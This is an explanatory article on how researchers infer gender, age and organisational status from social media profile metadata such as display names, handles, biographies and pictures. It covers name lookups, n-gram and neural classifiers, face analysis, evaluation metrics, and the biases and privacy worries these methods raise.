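# Inferring gender, age and organisational status from social media profiles, and the privacy risks

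## What a public profile shows, and why accounts are classified without their posts

Demographic inference from social media profiles is the use of software to guess the gender and age bracket of whoever runs an account, and whether the account represents one person or an organisation. Computer scientists class it as attribute inference, which means predicting a characteristic that someone has not stated from data they have disclosed. Researchers want these guesses because they can collect enormous numbers of opinions from social media, but the platforms publish almost nothing about the age or gender of the people who hold them. Twitter, which became X in 2023, had no field for gender, according to the sociology site The Society Pages, yet much of the research concerns it. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) reviewed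 91 studies, 57 of which used Twitter.

Some methods use an account's posts, and others use its contacts. A narrower group uses only profile metadata, meaning what an account shows about itself apart from its posts. M3, a classifier that Wang, Hale and colleagues described in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019), belongs to this group. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New machine learning algorithm can predict age and gender* (2019) announced it as a tool that needs "just your Twitter profile".

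### The four fields

M3 reads four fields, and most profile-based methods use some subset of them. An invented account shows what they look like:

- Display name: Marlene K.
- Handle: @marlene_k71
- Biography: "Retired nurse. Choir, runner beans, grandchildren, in no fixed order."
- Profile picture: a grey-haired person in sunglasses, holding up a very large marrow.

The display name is free text that its owner can change at will. The handle is the account's unique identifier. Papers use "username" for either one. Wang and colleagues use it for the display name, while *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the handle.

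A human reader would probably infer from the first name that Marlene is a woman, and from the rest of the profile that she is well past 40. The number in the handle could be a birth year, an age, or digits added because the shorter handle was taken. "Retired" and "grandchildren" point to an older person, though nurses can retire at 55. The picture is consistent with these inferences but doesn't confirm them. Nothing on the page proves that Marlene exists. If the picture were a logo and the biography read "We deliver across the county", the same display name would start to look like the name of a catering firm.

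Yang and colleagues list many more such cues to explain why a large language model might manage the task. Names such as Linda and Robert, family photographs and landscapes suggest an older user, while names such as Jayden and Chloe and anime or gaming pictures suggest a younger one. These are tendencies drawn from earlier literature, and they have many exceptions, such as people in their fifties who like anime.

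Account holders are often wrong about how much a stranger can see. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* examined accounts whose owners had volunteered their handles. Among owners who thought their account was private or were not sure, 83% had a public one. Even for private accounts, the researchers could read basic metadata such as the account's age and total number of tweets.

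### Three questions with fixed answers

Software needs a closed list of answers, so researchers cut the reader's impressions down to three classification tasks.

Studies nearly always divide gender into two classes. Wang and colleagues say they treat gender as a performance that people play up or down through name, style and picture. However, they trained M3 only on self-declared women and men, and leave non-binary identities to future work. Knowles, Carroll and Dredze (2016), in *Demographer*, a paper on guessing gender from names, list the two-way split among their "false assumptions".

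Researchers sort ages into a few brackets. M3 has four: 18 and under, 19 to 29, 30 to 39, and 40 or over. Wang and colleagues chose them partly to match census tables and partly because human judges also struggle with finer brackets. In the studies that Cesare and colleagues reviewed, average scores fell from 0.91 with two brackets to 0.73 with three and 0.71 with four, where 1 is perfect. The comparison is rough because the studies used different data. The width of the brackets also affects what counts as a mistake. The 71 in Marlene's handle could be her age, or it could be her birth year, which would make her about 55. M3's top bracket covers both ages, so confusing them would not count as a mistake. Yang and colleagues use six brackets, the last starting at 65, which puts the two ages in different brackets. They also let the model answer "unknown".

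The last task is to classify organisation status, meaning whether an account represents a group or institution. This matters because gender and age do not apply to a company or a charity. Wood-Doughty, Mahajan and Dredze (2018), in *Johns Hopkins or johnny-hopkins*, give the example of a study of opinions on vaccination, which should not count the official account of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an individual. They cite an estimate that 9.4% of Twitter accounts belong to brands or organisations. Their classifier assumes that every account belongs to either an individual or an organisation, and they leave bots to separate software.

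### The case for ignoring posts

Posts are informative, and more than half of the gender studies in the review by Cesare and colleagues relied on them. In *Predicting Twitter User Demographics from Names Alone* (Wood-Doughty, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), a classifier that used each user's 200 most recent tweets got gender right 86.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the best classifier that used only the display name and handle. Combining the two kinds of evidence raised accuracy to 91% in an exploratory test.

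Collecting 200 tweets from each account is difficult. A researcher typically starts from a stream, for instance a random 1% of all tweets, in which an account that posts 100 times a month will appear about once a month. Wood-Doughty and colleagues describe a collection of 1.6 million tweets about flu and allergies in which 71% of users had a single tweet and 97% had five or fewer. To judge those users fairly by their posts, the researcher would have to download their history. When Cesare and colleagues wrote, Twitter allowed 900 such requests every fifteen minutes, so a million accounts would take eleven and a half days at one request each. In their work on organisations, Wood-Doughty and colleagues dropped a planned comparison with an older tool, Humanizr, because it needed 200 tweets from each of 180,000 users. Profiles are easier to collect because every tweet comes with the user's display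 name, handle and biography. Only the picture needs a separate download.

Many accounts have posted little or nothing, so spending longer collecting posts would not solve that problem. *Are 140 Characters Enough?* (2014) describes a six-month collection from 2009 in which a third of accounts had at most one tweet, 73% had ten or fewer, and only 1.4% had 300 or more. In 2021, Pew found that the most active quarter of US adults on Twitter produced 97% of tweets by US adults, while the other three quarters posted a median of zero tweets a month. On TikTok, the most active quarter produced 98% of public content, according to a later Pew survey reported in Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users* (2024). *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) reports that about 10% of registered users on Bluesky, a younger network, were active on an average day in December 2024, although a user who is absent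 one day may well post on another.

The most recent figures suggest that people are posting even less. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its survey method in between and calls the trend indicative, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) followed activity on X, YouTube and Gab, a loosely moderated network, and found that inequality between users stayed broadly stable within each platform. The likes and replies that people received were more consistently unequal than their posting. The X data end in early 2023, and the paper gives no single share to compare with Pew's. However, one of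 its datasets shows how few posts a researcher may have to work with, as it contains 151,000 posts about NASA from 77,000 accounts over ten months, just under two posts per account.

A researcher could exclude accounts that rarely post, but that would change who is in the sample. In Pew's data, 44% of high-volume tweeters were aged 18 to 29, against 20% of the rest. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, finds from US election surveys that the most partisan users are also the most active, and that casual users are disengaging. A method that works only on prolific accounts will therefore, at least on Twitter, describe a younger and more partisan group than the platform's users as a whole. The skew differs between platforms. On TikTok, Pew saw no significant difference by gender, education or party in who had ever posted. Even if quiet accounts are included, software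 may not classify them well, since people who post little may not have filled in much of a profile either.

Classifying accounts without their posts also avoids circular reasoning, which would be a problem even if everyone posted daily. Suppose a classifier has learned that women use more emoticons and sorts accounts by gender partly on that basis. A linguist who then compares how the two groups write will find that women use more emoticons, but the finding will be worthless because the classifier used emoticons to form the groups. Men who write that way will have been misclassified as women, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The same circularity threatens any study of opinion that analyses the words the classifier has already used. Wang and colleagues left tweets out mainly because so many users appear only rarely in a stream, and they count avoiding this circularity as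 an added advantage.

WIA Report's *Scholarly Study Examines Gender Differences in Language Use on Twitter* (2012) describes a large study in which researchers assigned gender from user names, then compared the writing in more than nine million English-language tweets. Women used more emoticons, pronouns and words for emotions. Because the researchers hadn't used the tweets to assign gender, the result could have come out otherwise. Classifying accounts without their posts doesn't fully separate gender assignment from language, though, since a method that reads biographies still uses some of the person's writing. A name-based method is also likely to miss women with user names like "nightbus_42", who may write differently from women with plainly feminine ones.

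Profiles attract researchers because they are easy to work with, and this ease worries privacy scholars. Software can classify even a person who posts nothing, as some of Ofcom's interviewees now do, because the profile still shows a name and perhaps a picture.

### How researchers score the guesses

To test a classifier, researchers need a label for each account to treat as the correct answer. Some labels are self-reported. Knowles and colleagues, for example, tested their tool on Twitter users who had stated a gender on a linked blog. Others come from a rule, as when Wang and colleagues searched biographies for phrases like "26 y/o". Annotators can also assign labels by looking at the account. Yang and colleagues had annotators judge gender from pronouns, first names and selfies, and left out the profiles that remained ambiguous. A high score against annotators' labels means that the software's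 output matches human impressions of fairly clear cases, though the account holders might disagree with both.

The scores themselves are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a classifier for organisation status runs on 1,000 accounts, with these invented results:

| Label | Classifier answers "organisation" | Classifier answers "individual" | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 72 | 18 | 10 | 100 |
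| Individual | 48 | 792 | 60 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 810 | 70 | 1,000 |

The base rate of organisations, meaning how common they are among the accounts, is 10%. Coverage is the share of accounts that get any answer, here 93%. Precision is the share of accounts given a label that deserve it: of the 120 that the classifier called organisations, 72 were, so precision for organisations is 60%. Recall is the share of accounts deserving a label that receive it, which is 72 out of 100, or 72%. (Some papers leave the unanswered accounts out of this sum, which would raise it to 80%.)

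Accuracy, the share of answered accounts that are classified correctly, is 93%. This is only slightly better than the 90% that a program would score by always answering "individual". The same problem occurs in real data. On the Twitter data that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used for organisations, always answering "individual" scored 89.5% and the best classifier scored 94.8%. Cesare and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy when one class is much larger than another, but the studies in their review reported it more often than any other measure.

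Macro-F1 corrects for this by counting the rare class as much as the common one. The F1 score for each class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. In the table, F1 is 0.65 for organisations and 0.93 for individuals, and their average, 0.79, is the macro-F1. The program that labels every account "individual" has a macro-F1 of 0.47.

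Precision also depends on the base rate. If the same invented classifier is run on 500 organisations and 500 individuals, with the same error rates, its precision for organisations rises from 60% to 93%, only because there are fewer individuals to mistake for organisations. A test on a balanced sample therefore overstates how precise a tool will be on ordinary accounts.

Low coverage can also inflate accuracy, since a classifier that answers only the easy cases will rarely be wrong. On a test set of names from Wikidata, a public database, one version of the tool by Knowles and colleagues was right about 99% of the names it classified, but it classified only 39% of them. When they made it classify nearly all the names, its accuracy was 88%. They use "F1" to mean the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage, so their F1 figures can't be compared with macro-F1 figures from other studies.

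## Gender and age from display names and handles

### Looking the name up

The simplest way to guess gender from a display name is to look up its first word in birth records. The US Social Security Administration publishes how many girls and boys received each first name in every year since 1880. In *What's in a Name?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) counted 98,400 different names in these records up to 2018. About 89% of them appear for only one sex. The rest appear for both, so assigning them a gender requires a rule.

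Wendy Liu and Derek Ruths proposed one in 2013. Their score for a name is

(M − F) ÷ (M + F)

where M and F stand for how often men and women bear the name in the US census. A name that only men bear scores 1, and a name that only women bear scores −1. Mueller and Stumme (2016), in *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter*, give the examples of John (0.993), Ashley (−0.912) and Kim (−0.728). Liu and Ruths relied on the name alone only if its score was beyond 0.85 in either direction. A lookup with that threshold classifies John and Ashley but answers "unknown" for Kim, even though a score of −0.728 means that about 86% of Kims are women.

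However, ambiguous names like Kim account for little of the lost coverage. Mueller and Stumme applied the threshold to 6,942 Twitter accounts, split evenly between men and women. It classified 2,962 accounts, and 91% of the results matched the gender that annotators had assigned from the profile picture. Of the remaining 3,980 accounts, only 272 had a name that was on the list but scored too low. The other 3,708, or 53% of the whole sample, had no name on the list. Liu and Ruths had run into the same problem. *What Your Username Says About You* (Jaech and Ostendorf, 2015) reports that more than half of Liu and Ruths's users had a name of unknown gender association, and Mueller and Stumme put the figure at about two thirds.

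Some of the missing names are ordinary ones that the US census list leaves out. Others are nicknames ("Big Daddy C"), names without spaces ("AlanLeong"), strings that look like handles ("swagboiboo504") or not names at all ("Married To Bieber"). A bigger dictionary helps only with the ordinary ones. When Mueller and Stumme replaced the census list of 5,163 names with one of 45,513 names from 51 regions, the number of accounts without a score fell only from 4,790 to 4,323, out of 9,060, and accuracy dropped slightly. One likely reason for the drop is that some names differ in gender between countries, as Jean does between France and England.

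Coverage is lower still in an unfiltered sample. The birth-record list that Knowles and colleagues used contained 31% of the half a million different names they collected from Twitter's public stream in July 2016.

### Reading fragments of names

Software can still guess the gender of an unlisted name from its spelling. The usual method splits the name into character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, and learns from labelled names which runs are more common among women or men. The classifier by Knowles and colleagues uses up to four letters at each end of the name, and whether the first and last letters are vowels. It can therefore guess that an unfamiliar name containing "anna" probably belongs to a woman. Adding the classifier to the name list raised coverage of the Twitter names from 31% to 70%. The remaining 30% probably contained no Latin letters, the only characters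 the tool reads.

The last letters of a name are especially informative about gender. In the US birth records, Hu and colleagues found that 34.7% of women have a first name ending in "a", compared with 1% of men. Names ending in "ua" are an exception: 98% of people with them are male, mostly because of the name Joshua. Because position matters, they added markers at the start and end of each name. Without them, the "ia" that ends Julia looks the same as the "ia" in the middle of Brian.

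Guessing gender from spelling alone is much less accurate than a good dictionary match. Mueller and Stumme's classifier, which used features such as a final vowel and the number of rounded vowels, got 70.9% of dictionary names right. When they applied it to names missing from the census list, only 3% of accounts were left without a score, and accuracy over all accounts rose from 62.8% to 69.2%.

More training data helps a lot. Hu and colleagues trained an n-gram model to predict gender, using first names from a set of 21 million that Yahoo users had given when registering. It was right for 87.6% of test users, compared with 72.9% for a model that used the pages people had viewed. When they trained the n-gram model on US birth records, its accuracy on Yahoo's international users was only 79.1%. People probably also give their real name more often when they register for an email account than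 when they fill in a display name.

Gender is harder to infer from handles than from display names. In *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (2011), Burger, Henderson and colleagues trained n-gram classifiers on about 150,000 users. Jaech and Ostendorf report that the classifiers were right for 89% of users from the full name in the profile and 77% from the handle, compared with roughly 55% for always guessing the more common gender. The 89% may be hard to repeat. Wood-Doughty and colleagues ran a similar n-gram model on 58,046 of these users whose accounts were still available, and it was right for 82% to 83%.

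The gap between display names and handles exists because any number of people can use the display name "Emily", but only one can have the handle @emily. The others have to add a surname, a hobby or a number, usually with no space to show where the name ends.

### Splitting a handle into pieces

Jaech and Ostendorf tried to recover the missing word boundaries in handles. N-grams ignore these boundaries, so the fragment "guy" turns up inside the surname Nguyen, and "miss" inside "mission". Jaech and Ostendorf's method splits @taylorswift13 into "taylor", "swift" and "13", which also appear in many other handles.

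Morfessor, the program that finds the pieces, needs no labels. It searches for the list of pieces that describes a large collection of handles most compactly. Keeping every handle whole would make the list enormous, while cutting everything into single letters would make the list tiny but require many pieces to write out each handle. "Taylor" is on the list because it saves space in so many handles.

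The classifier then chooses the class c that maximises

p(c) × p(m₁|c) × p(m₂|c) × … × p(mₙ|c)

Here p(c) is the base rate of the class, and p(m|c) is how often piece m occurs among the pieces in that class's handles. Take the invented handle @mattslady84. Suppose that the software splits it into four pieces, that women and men are equally common, and that training has produced these probabilities, which are also invented:

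| Piece | p(piece given woman) | p(piece given man) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| matt | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | man, 10 to 1 |
| s | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | neither |
| lady | 0.0030 | 0.0001 | woman, 30 to 1 |
| 84 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | man, 1.2 to 1 |

Multiplying the values in each column together, and then multiplying each product by the base rate of 0.5, gives 3.0 × 10⁻¹² for a woman and 1.2 × 10⁻¹² for a man. The classifier predicts "woman", with a probability of 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 1.2), or 71%.

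That is probably the right answer, but the calculation ignores the meaning of the phrase "Matt's lady". The order of the pieces does not change the product, so @ladysmatt84 would get the same score, although most readers would take its owner for a man. The result also depends on the base rate. On a site where three quarters of the accounts belong to men, the same calculation would label both handles "man".

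To train and test the method, Jaech and Ostendorf collected 44,000 handles from the dating site OkCupid, half from men seeking women and half from women seeking men, in 27 US cities. They kept a tenth for testing. They also used 3.5 million unlabelled handles from the messaging app Snapchat, for which they cite a news report of a 2014 leak. Morfessor learned its pieces from 1.5 million of these. They used the other 2 million for self-training, in which the classifier guesses a gender for each handle, sets aside guesses with less than 60% confidence, and trains again on the rest together with the labelled handles.

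| Features | Error, labelled handles only | Error after self-training |
|---|---|---|
| 3-character n-grams | 28.7% | 32.0% |
| 4-character n-grams | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| Learned pieces | 27.8% | 25.8% |

With labelled handles only, the learned pieces had an error rate just 0.9 points lower than n-grams, a difference of about 40 of the 4,400 test handles. Self-training improved the piece-based classifier but made the n-gram classifiers worse, so the lowest error rates were 25.8% for pieces with self-training and 28.7% for n-grams without it. The pieces that most strongly indicated gender included "guy", "mike" and "josh" for men and "girl", "marie" and "lady" for women. The handles came from a dating site, where people have a reason to advertise their gender, so handles elsewhere may reveal less.

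### Neural networks that read characters

Neural networks can learn which combinations of characters help predict gender. One design that Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested, a recurrent network, reads the name one character at a time and builds up a list of numbers that summarises it. Further layers then turn that list into a probability for each gender. Another, a convolutional network, scans the name in windows of two or three characters. Both can process emoji and odd punctuation.

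The best network scored 84.3%, only one or two points above the n-gram classifier. Training data again made more difference than the type of model. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained only on birth records, the networks scored 63% to 66% on Twitter names, compared with 78% for the n-gram classifier. They attribute this to the networks learning more complicated patterns, which may not carry over from official names to Twitter names. Hu and colleagues found that their networks did no better than a simple n-gram model.

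Wood-Doughty and colleagues also compared networks given only the display name with networks given both the display name and the handle. Among those trained on Twitter data, adding the handle raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points and sometimes lowered it. The handle often repeats the display name, so methods that use handles are most useful on sites that show only a handle.

Another way to classify rare names is to look at whom their bearers know. Ye and Skiena (2019), in *The Secret Lives of Names?*, mapped names so that those often found among the same Twitter users' contacts were close together. The method then assigns a rare name the majority gender of its neighbours. It can confuse nationality with gender. For example, the nearest neighbour of Rocco is Francesca, which is also Italian but female. Once trained on contact data, the method needs only the name.

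Large language models need no special training to infer gender from names, because their training data already contains so many. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models the full names of 100,000 Florida voters, and the models matched the voters' self-reported gender 96% to 99% of the time. Electoral rolls don't contain invented names such as "Big Daddy C", however, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurately the models would infer gender from display names.

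### Age from fashions in names and from digits

First names go in and out of fashion, so a name is also evidence of when its owner was born. *Explore Spatiotemporal and Demographic Characteristics of Human Mobility via Twitter* (2015) reports from US birth records that 73% of Jeffs were born between 1956 and 1971, and 83% of Mias after 2000. The study used these records to sort Twitter users into three age groups, leaving out names that weren't clearly enough associated with one group.

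Birth counts alone make people look too old, because many of those born long ago have died. The probability that a living person with a given name was born in a given year is proportional to

births with that name in that year × share of people born that year who are still alive

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 babies received a name in 1940 and 5,000 in 1970, and that 40% of the older group and 90% of the younger are still alive. There are then 4,000 living people with the name from 1940 and 4,500 from 1970, so a living person from these two groups is more likely to have been born in 1970. For a social media account, the calculation should also account for how many people of each age use the platform.

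A first name suggests a range of birth years, and how useful that range is depends on the age brackets. A Jeff born when the name was most popular is now between about 55 and 70, so he fits safely in an over-40 bracket. A Mia born after 2000 could be at primary school or in her mid-twenties. Names such as Elizabeth, which never really go out of fashion, narrow down age even less.

In their 2017 review, Cesare and colleagues found hardly any studies that matched names to their popularity over time, except to build training data. The character networks by Wood-Doughty and colleagues don't predict age.

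Language models have done badly at guessing age from names. AlNuaimi and colleagues asked their twelve models for each Florida voter's birth date. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was off by 15.0 years on average. Answering "1970" for everyone would have been off by 16.2 years, and every other model that gave enough usable answers did worse than this baseline. The models favoured round years such as 1990, and most guessed that people were younger than they were. These models are now old, and the comparison didn't include looking names up in birth records, so it doesn't show how accurate the best possible guess from a name would be.

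More recent models do associate names with generations. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. The choices varied with the age and gender associated with each name, and gender had the larger effect. However, choosing a name for a sentence is a different task from estimating a person's age from their name.

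Many handles also end in digits, which can be a clue to age. *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (2011) found that more than 18% of the handles it examined consisted of the owner's first or last name, or both, with digits added. It suggests that people whose preferred handle is taken often add their birth year or birth date. This seems plausible, but the paper did not check the digits against known ages. Software that read the 13 in @taylorswift13 as a birth year would conclude that Taylor Swift was born in 2013, when she was born on 13 December 1989.

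Jaech and Ostendorf's gender rule could in principle handle this uncertainty. With age brackets as the classes, the software would learn how often "84" or "13" occurs in handles from each bracket, whatever the digits mean. This would require a large set of handles from users whose ages are known. Jaech and Ostendorf tested only gender and language.

### Where names fail

Some names are common for both women and men. In 2018, 8,053 American girls and 2,098 boys were named Avery. Hu and colleagues found that the largest errors were mostly on unisex names such as Robin. A surname can help because it hints at the culture the first name comes from. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. A network that used both names was only 1.1 percentage points more accurate overall than one that used first names alone, but about 10 points more accurate on the names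 split most evenly between women and men.

The gender associated with a name can also change over time. *Jane, John … Leslie?* therefore describes a lookup that uses only records from the relevant period. Applying this to a social media account is circular, because the researcher would need to know the owner's age to choose the right records.

Human judges can't always establish a user's gender from a name. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared a name tool with human judges on names from the programming site Stack Overflow. For names that fit neither gender clearly, the tool's F1 score was only about 50%. In 17 cases where the tool gave no answer, the judges still chose a gender, picking "male" 14 times. They may have recognised the names or guessed.

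Transliteration, which means writing a name in another alphabet, creates a different problem because a Persian name can have several reasonable Latin spellings and a dictionary may contain only one. In *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms*, Bijary, Ebadpour and Tajbakhsh (2025) released a list of about 26,000 Persian names with Latin spellings, and software that estimates gender from the entries closest to a given name. The software measures closeness by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one spelling into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one. It would correctly treat Maryam and Mariam as near matches, since they differ by one letter in six. However, Amir, a man's name, is also one letter away from Amira, a woman's name. The paper reports no accuracy test of the method.

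Commercial tools have trouble with Persian names as well. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Genderize.io and Namsor disagreed on 13.2% of Persian names, compared with 3.5% of English ones. Using several tools is a common precaution. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) compares four, one of which combines 36 sources covering more than 150 countries. It still warns that the tools can be wrong about individuals, particularly those whose names cross linguistic borders.

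Gender is even harder to infer from Chinese names written in Latin letters. In Chinese script, a given name may include a character used almost only for women, such as one meaning "beautiful", or almost only for men, such as one meaning "brave". Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling, loses this information because different characters can share a spelling. "Li", for example, can mean "beautiful", "strength" or many other things.

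Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested several tools on 10,000 Pinyin given names. They took the number of women and men with each name from records of about 30 million shareholders in Chinese companies. They deliberately included many ambiguous names, so the tools did worse than they would on a typical group of Chinese people.

| Tool | Names it labels | Labels that match the name's majority gender |
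|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% |

The language models look more accurate mainly because they answer "unknown" so often. On the 735 names that both Claude Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each matched the majority gender 85.4% of the time. Gemini was still more accurate than Genderize.io on the names they both labelled, at 87.7% against 80.9%. In a separate sample of 300 political scientists, most with Western names, every tool was right for 97% or 98% of the people it labelled.

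Better software can't remove the whole difference. A program that assigned every Pinyin name in the test its majority gender would still be wrong about one bearer in five, because so many of the names belong to both women and men. For the most ambiguous names, it would be right 55.5% of the time, compared with 51% or 52% for the tools that Pipal and colleagues tested.

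## Gender and age from biographies and profile pictures

### Statements and hints in biographies

Some people state their gender or age in their biography. "26 y/o dude" gives both, and "mother of two" gives a gender and makes the youngest ages unlikely. Pronouns such as "she/her" are almost as direct, although saying how you want to be referred to isn't quite the same as stating a gender. Software that allows only two genders has no correct option for "they/them".

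Other biographies offer only hints. "Year 11" means an English pupil is 15 or 16, provided the biography is up to date. "Class of 2009" suggests a birth year around 1991 if the person was leaving school, or around 1987 if they were leaving university. Occupations and hobbies are weaker evidence. Most nurses are women, but many are men, and people of any age can join a choir.

Simple pattern rules can find outright statements of gender and age in biographies. In *#greysanatomy vs. #yankees*, a study of how different groups use hashtags, An and Weber (2016) treated users as men if their biography contained "boy", "guy", "husband", "father", "dad" or "dude", and as women if it contained "girl", "wife", "mother" or "mom". For age, they looked for phrases like "26 years old" and its abbreviations. The age rule wrongly matched "11yr public school teacher" and "20 years experience in Macintosh support",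 and a man who writes "my wife chose this photo" would match the list for women. The lists contain no pronouns, though adding them would be easy.

The larger problem is that few people state their age. In *DADIT*, Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of Italian Twitter users from the followers of 802 politicians and parties. They obtained tweets from 2.1 million of these followers before Twitter closed its free research access in early 2023. By comparing display names with a list of Italian first names, they could assign a gender to 1.3 million users (62%). They then searched every biography and tweet for an age or birth year, but found one for only 33,000 users (1.6%).

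Many profiles also leave fields empty. Lupo and colleagues kept about 20,000 users for whom they had both an age and a gender. Of the users in their training set, 80% had a profile picture but only 47% had a biography. They cite a Pew count from 2022 in which almost 27% of US adults on Twitter had no biography and 14% had no photo.

### Turning statements into training data

Few users state their age, but on a large platform enough do to train a classifier for everyone else. Wang and colleagues searched biographies from a 10% sample of Twitter between 2014 and 2017, using patterns in English, Spanish, French, German and Swedish. They also collected ages from tweets that wished someone a happy birthday, and adjusted all ages to the present day. After adding about half a million photographs of actors and people on Wikipedia, they had 3.98 million gender labels and 1.2 million age labels.

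If M3 had been trained on these biographies as written, it could have scored almost perfectly by learning the pattern rule and ignoring everything else, because every biography that contained "mother" would have had the label "woman". It would then have been no use for biographies without such a word. Wang and colleagues therefore masked the revealing words, replacing each with a placeholder. For example, if "26" and "dude" are masked in the invented biography "26 y/o dude. Sheffield. Five-a-side on Tuesdays, physio on Wednesdays.", M3 has to learn whatever it can from the football and the physiotherapy.

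Masking doesn't make people who state their age typical of those who don't. Cesare and colleagues suggest that those who mention their age may be mostly teenagers and people reaching milestone birthdays. Wang and colleagues had far more users in the two younger age brackets than in the two older ones, so they used fewer of the younger users and repeated examples of the older ones. This balanced the numbers, but a 45-year-old who announces their age on Twitter may still write differently from one who doesn't.

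Lupo and colleagues also used masking in their tests. They removed ages and birth years from biographies and tweets, and withheld display names, to see how well classifiers would do on users who had disclosed neither. When they included display names, the gender classifier was almost perfect, which was bound to happen because the gender labels had come from those names.

### From a face to a probability

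Many methods for classifying profile pictures look only at faces. They typically work in four steps:

1. A face detector searches the picture and draws a box around each face.
2. The software cuts out the box, often turns the face upright, and resizes it to a standard number of pixels. Everything outside the box disappears, including the marrow in Marlene's picture.
3. A neural network processes the pixels in layers. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as wrinkles around the eyes. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer.
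4. A formula turns the scores into probabilities.

For gender, the usual formula is

p(woman) = e^(score for woman) ÷ (e^(score for woman) + e^(score for man))

If the scores are 2.0 for "woman" and 0.5 for "man", the probability of "woman" is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65), or 82%.

Software can report age as a number or as a bracket. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, describe a system called DEX that gives a probability to each of 101 ages and then takes the average, weighted by those probabilities. In an invented example, a network gives a 20% chance that someone is 26, 40% that they are 28, 10% that they are 31 and 30% that they are 41. The weighted average is 31.8, which falls in M3's bracket for people aged 30 to 39, but the network gave that bracket a probability of only 10%, against 60% for 19 to 29. Software that reports an average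 age and software that reports the most likely bracket can therefore give conflicting results for the same face, even when they use the same network.

A face-based classifier can't give a meaningful answer if the picture has no face. When Lupo and colleagues tested one from 2015, they gave users with no face in their picture the most common answers, "male" and "above 40". If a picture had several faces, they took the average, which is reasonable for age if the people are about the same age, but not for gender if they are a man and a woman.

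In the 2010s, many researchers sent profile pictures to Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, which often found no face. It found one in only 49% of the pictures that An and Weber collected from active Twitter users in New York. The study in *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (2017) discarded every user whose picture had no recognisable face or more than one. That still left 937,308 users, but people who show their face may share different news from people who don't.

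The number of users a face-based method can classify also depends on the platform. *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (Zhong, Chang and colleagues, 2017) studied people who often had accounts on several networks. About 90% of the LinkedIn pictures showed exactly one face, compared with less than 60% on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, 15% showed a group. Sunglasses, which hide many signs of age, appeared in 7.3% of Facebook portraits and 2.1% of LinkedIn ones.

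Researchers checked the estimates from Face++ in several ways. An and Weber compared them with statements in biographies. *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media?* (2017), a study of clickbait readers, checked gender against names and age against biographies. *Who Makes Trends?* (2017) compared the estimates with three volunteers' judgments of 100 pictures.

| Study | Gender matches | Age |
|---|---|---|
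| An and Weber | 82% of women, 86% of men | within 3 years for 25%, within 11 years for 75% |
| *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media?* | 84% | average error of 5.2 years |
| *Who Makes Trends?* | 88% | correct age group for 68% |

Some of the mismatches are probably faults in the labels, such as the one for the teacher with 11 years' experience. Age was also hard for the volunteers in *Who Makes Trends?*, who agreed completely about gender but scored only 0.58 for agreement on age group, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Cesare and colleagues mention a study in which at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the age range of 96.6% of 1,000 Twitter users from their pictures. This is a looser test, because with four age ranges, at least two of three people answering at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the annotators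 were right.

### Reading the whole picture

M3 resizes the whole profile picture to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to DenseNet, a type of neural network for images, without first looking for a face. It returns a probability for each gender and age bracket even if the picture shows a logo, a dog or a football shirt.

These answers are often better than chance, because people's choice of picture is related to their gender and age. Cesare and colleagues describe a classifier that predicted Twitter users' gender with 71.4% accuracy from only five colours in their profile design. Wang and colleagues found that M3 had learned to associate certain sports with men, and that such associations partly explained why it could classify pictures that Face++ and Microsoft's face service couldn't.

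This increase in coverage comes from stereotypes. Suppose that 1,000 accounts have a football shirt as their picture, and that 700 belong to men and 300 to women. A well-trained network would give each account a 70% probability of belonging to a man. If the software chooses the more likely gender, it will label all 1,000 accounts "man", which is right for the 700 men but wrong for all 300 women. A researcher who used these labels to study interest in football would find no women in this group, which is the same circularity as with the emoticons.

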